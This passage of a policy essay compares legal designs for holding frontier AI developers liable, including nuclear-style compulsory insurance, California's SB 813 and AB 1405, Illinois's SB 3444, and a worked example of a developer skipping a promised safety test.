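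A federal law that lets private whistleblowers sue for the government may also be unconstitutional. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that Congress can't give them that power because the president hasn't appointed them. The government appealed. The judge relied on a clause about federal officers, which wouldn't prevent a state from allowing similar suits under its own law.

### Compulsory insurance for nuclear plants

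When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. The operator of a large reactor must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country owes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in yearly installments of about $25 million. The country has roughly 95 reactors, so the insurance and these payments together provide about $16 billion. Operators are not liable beyond that amount, and Congress has promised to consider what else victims need.

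In a serious accident, nuclear operators must give up most of their usual defenses, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. Insurers paid about $71 million over the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and families who had left their homes received cash within days. The system has therefore handled a moderate accident well, but no accident has required the layer of coverage that operators share, so it is unclear how the system would handle a catastrophe.

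Critics call the cap on nuclear companies' liability a subsidy, because the companies don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the subsidy was worth less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant, but any such estimate depends on a guess about the probability of a disaster. The cap weakens deterrence less than it might seem to, since most operators would run out of money long before they had paid for the destruction of a city.

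The act doesn't let anyone block a reactor. Opponents delayed nuclear plants mainly by challenging their licenses and environmental studies, as in *Calvert Cliffs*. An AI version of the act could therefore compensate victims without giving opponents a veto, provided Congress didn't tie compensation to a license.

The pool would be harder to copy because so few companies train frontier models. If five developers each owed up to $5 billion, they would provide up to $25 billion, which would cover the damage from a very large cyberattack but only about 1% of a $2 trillion disaster. Sharing the cost would also give each developer a reason to worry about its rivals' safety. Within a year of the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. AI developers compete much more directly than nuclear operators do, so they might refuse to open their laboratories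 to one another.

### What happened to the protection in SB 813

A safe harbor encourages companies to follow a standard by helping those that do defeat lawsuits. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies that follow a recognized cybersecurity standard a defense against some data-breach suits. California's SB 813 would have done something similar for AI, with private organizations checking compliance.

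The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the bill's March 2025 version, under which the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete defense unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in a certified driving system but puts the cars on public streets anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not have sued the company or the system's developer.

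Certifiers would have audited their own independence from the AI industry. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, thought only a handful of organizations, including itself, were qualified to become certifiers.

In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the defense with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a plaintiff could have overcome the presumption with admissible evidence to the contrary. The presumption was far weaker than the original defense, because anyone suing for negligence already has to prove carelessness. It also wouldn't have protected the developer against a claim that the product was defective, for which the developer's care may not matter.

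The legislature then removed the presumption as well. The bill summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) include it in 2025 but omit it once the bill replaces the certifiers with "independent verification organizations" overseen by a state commission. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists no liability protection among the bill's provisions in January 2026. By then the trade group TechNet was complaining that the bill "lacks clear incentives". It was right, because a developer would have paid for verification and received no liability protection in return.

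No tort protection survived in the law that Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require any developer to undergo an audit, and failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself make a company liable. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls the meaning unclear and suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. But Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of plaintiffs' lawyers, had told the Senate committee that courts could already consider compliance with such a standard. An audit could also hurt the developer if it revealed a problem that the developer then ignored.

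A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with state law must register by 2029 and must have no interest that would impair their independence. The state can remove auditors who break the rules and refer them to the attorney general. An executive order later brought the registry's opening forward to 2027. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the industry shouldn't "grade its own homework". Under SB 813, though, the company being assessed may pay the verifier, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

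OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, feared they would add to a patchwork of conflicting rules, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

### Protection in exchange for publishing

Illinois's SB 3444, introduced in February 2026, offered developers more protection from liability in exchange for meeting lighter requirements. According to the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a frontier developer wouldn't be liable for "critical harms" that it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The synopsis doesn't mention an independent audit.

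Fortune (2026) gives SB 3444's threshold as death or serious injury for at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage. Above that threshold, the bill does nearly the opposite of the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act. If a careless developer's model helped criminals kill 90 people, the families could sue under ordinary negligence law. If it helped them kill 110, the ARCH Act would make the developer pay without proof of fault, while SB 3444 would require the families to prove recklessness. SB 3444 would therefore give developers less reason to prevent disasters above the threshold than smaller ones.

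OpenAI backed the bill, but Anthropic opposed it, and an Anthropic official called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". On May 22 the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee, as the Illinois General Assembly's record shows. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires audits and has no such liability shield. Both companies supported SB 315, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

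In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a narrower federal safe harbor, the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. It would protect developers when their AI makes a mistake while a professional, such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, is using it to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish how the model works, what instructions govern its behavior, and where it is known to fail, and keep that information up to date. Reckless or fraudulent developers would get no protection. Congress has not passed the bill.

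If a doctor relied on an AI system that missed a tumor, the patient could still sue the doctor for malpractice but not the developer for negligence. That makes some sense if the doctor knew the system's weaknesses and could have checked the scan. But a developer that disclosed that its system misses 5% of small tumors would keep its protection without fixing the problem. Its main reason to improve the system would be that doctors and their insurers might otherwise stop using it.

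### Does a safe harbor make companies safer?

Supporters argue that legal protection makes companies more willing to accept outside checks and lets them predict what safety will cost. In the earlier example of a possible $10 billion judgment, the expected cost ranged from $100 million to $1 billion. With a reliable safe harbor, the developer could replace most of that uncertain cost with the price of an audit. The academics who supported SB 813 added that independent experts could update standards faster than a government agency.

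The Senate Judiciary Committee mainly objected that a protected company has little economic reason to do more than the certificate requires. For example, a developer might know of a $5 million test that the standard doesn't require but that would prevent $10 million in expected harm. The developer will run the test if it has to pay for the harm, but with full immunity it saves $5 million by skipping it. The committee also feared that certifiers competing for customers would lower their standards.

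Whether a safe harbor helps therefore depends largely on who knows more about the remaining risks. If the standard lists nearly every worthwhile precaution, fully protecting companies that comply does little harm. That seems unlikely for frontier AI, because companies discover new dangers in their own models and standards take years to write. In a letter against AB 1405, business groups described the supply of AI auditors as "virtually non-existent". Such a shortage is a good reason not to mandate audits for now, and an even stronger reason not to grant immunity to companies that pass them.

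A state also doesn't need to offer immunity in exchange for audits if it can require them, as Illinois has. A compromise would be to protect audited companies only from punitive damages. Victims could still recover their losses, and the company would still have a reason to run the $5 million test. However, this would weaken proposals like Weil's, which rely on punitive damages.

### One release under six designs

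A hypothetical release shows how these designs would differ in practice. A developer called Larkspur plans to release a model on March 1. Larkspur promised five tests in its published framework, but it decides to skip the fifth, which would check whether criminals could use the model to shut down hospital computers. Running the test and fixing what it finds would cost $10 million, and the resulting one-month delay would cost another $20 million in profit.

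The test would cost Larkspur $30 million and cut the chance of an attack that does $3 billion of harm from 2% to 0.5%, preventing $45 million in expected harm. Larkspur can pay at most $1 billion. An advocacy group wants to stop every new model, including those whose developers have run all their tests. To isolate the effects of each design, this example assumes that design is the only form of enforcement available.

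Under attorney-general-only enforcement, the attorney general can seek a $1 million penalty and an injunction. The advocacy group can only write to the attorney general. If an employee reports the missing test in February, a judge could order Larkspur to run it before the release. But the order would only make Larkspur do what it had promised, so being caught would cost little more than complying from the start. With a 30% chance of being caught, skipping the test saves an average of about $20.7 million.

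If only injured parties can sue, and only for damages, nobody can sue to stop the release. After an attack, the hospitals would have to prove that Larkspur was careless. Even if they were certain to win, a 2% chance of losing $1 billion amounts to $20 million in expected damages, which is less than the test costs. If Larkspur could pay the full $3 billion, its expected damages would be $60 million, and it would run the test. A developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing, whatever the advocacy group thought of its model.

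Among these designs, fixed damages per violation are the strongest deterrent but the least accurate. At $1,000 for each of 10 million users, one skipped test would create a $10 billion claim. Larkspur would run the test if it saw more than a 3% chance of losing its $1 billion to such a claim. But a developer that ran every test and published its report a day late might face the same claim. After an attack, users could collect even if they had lost nothing, while a hospital hit by the attack couldn't collect if it didn't use the model.

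A citizen suit for an injunction gives the advocacy group its best opportunity. If the statute requires "adequate" testing and any resident can enforce it, the group can sue a careful developer in February and argue that the fifth test should have used other methods. A judge who wanted to hear from experts might halt the release for six months, which would cost the developer $120 million in profit even though it had broken no rule. Filing a suit under CEQA often stops a building, but filing alone wouldn't stop the release. The group can criticize a published test without inside information, but it would need some to discover that Larkspur had skipped a test.

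A screened citizen suit would combine the Clean Water Act's notice rule, the attorney general's power to dismiss under the False Claims Act, and a duty limited to running the promised tests. A careful developer could answer the group's notice with its test records, and the attorney general could end a suit that went ahead anyway. But a 60-day wait is too long against Larkspur. If the group gave notice on February 1, it couldn't sue until early April, a month after the release. The Clean Water Act allows immediate suits over some toxic discharges, and an AI statute could do the same for an imminent release. The statute should also keep some penalty for companies that run the test only after receiving a notice, as California's reformed PAGA does for employers. Otherwise Larkspur could wait for a notice before running the test and face no penalty.

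Under strict liability and compulsory insurance, Larkspur needs $3 billion of coverage before it can release the model. Before the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium is $60 million without the test and $15 million with it. The test saves $45 million in premiums, so Larkspur runs it. The advocacy group has no case to bring. But an insurer that can't judge the test would charge the same either way, and Larkspur would again have little reason to run it. If every insurer refused to cover the model, Larkspur couldn't release it at all, however safe it was.

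| Design | Who could stop the release | How soon | Who pays if harm follows | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney-general-only enforcement | The attorney general, through a judge | Days or weeks after learning of the breach | Victims bear the loss | Someone tells the attorney general in time, and the office acts |
| Damages for injured parties only | Nobody | Never | Larkspur, up to $1 billion, if careless; victims bear the rest | Victims can prove carelessness, and Larkspur can pay |
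| Fixed damages per violation | Nobody | Never, though fear of a claim may delay it | Larkspur pays its users, harmed or not | How courts count violations |
| Citizen suit for an injunction | Any resident, through a judge | Weeks after filing | Victims bear the loss | How vague the duty is, and how readily judges halt a release |
| Screened citizen suit | A resident, if the breach continues and the government doesn't act | About two months after notice, or at once with an emergency exception | Victims bear the loss | Outsiders can learn which tests Larkspur ran |
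| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | Insurers, by refusing coverage | Before the release | The insurer, up to $3 billion | Insurers can judge the risk and are willing to cover it |

Legislatures can combine these designs, and SB 53 already leaves negligence suits in place alongside the attorney general's penalties. If Larkspur faced both a negligence suit and an attorney general who could seek an injunction, skipping the test would cost it about $23 million on average, still less than the $30 million cost of running it. Raising the maximum penalty from $1 million to $24 million would be enough to make running the test cheaper. The calculation assumes the attorney general has a 30% chance of learning about the missing test before the release and the hospitals could prove carelessness after an attack.
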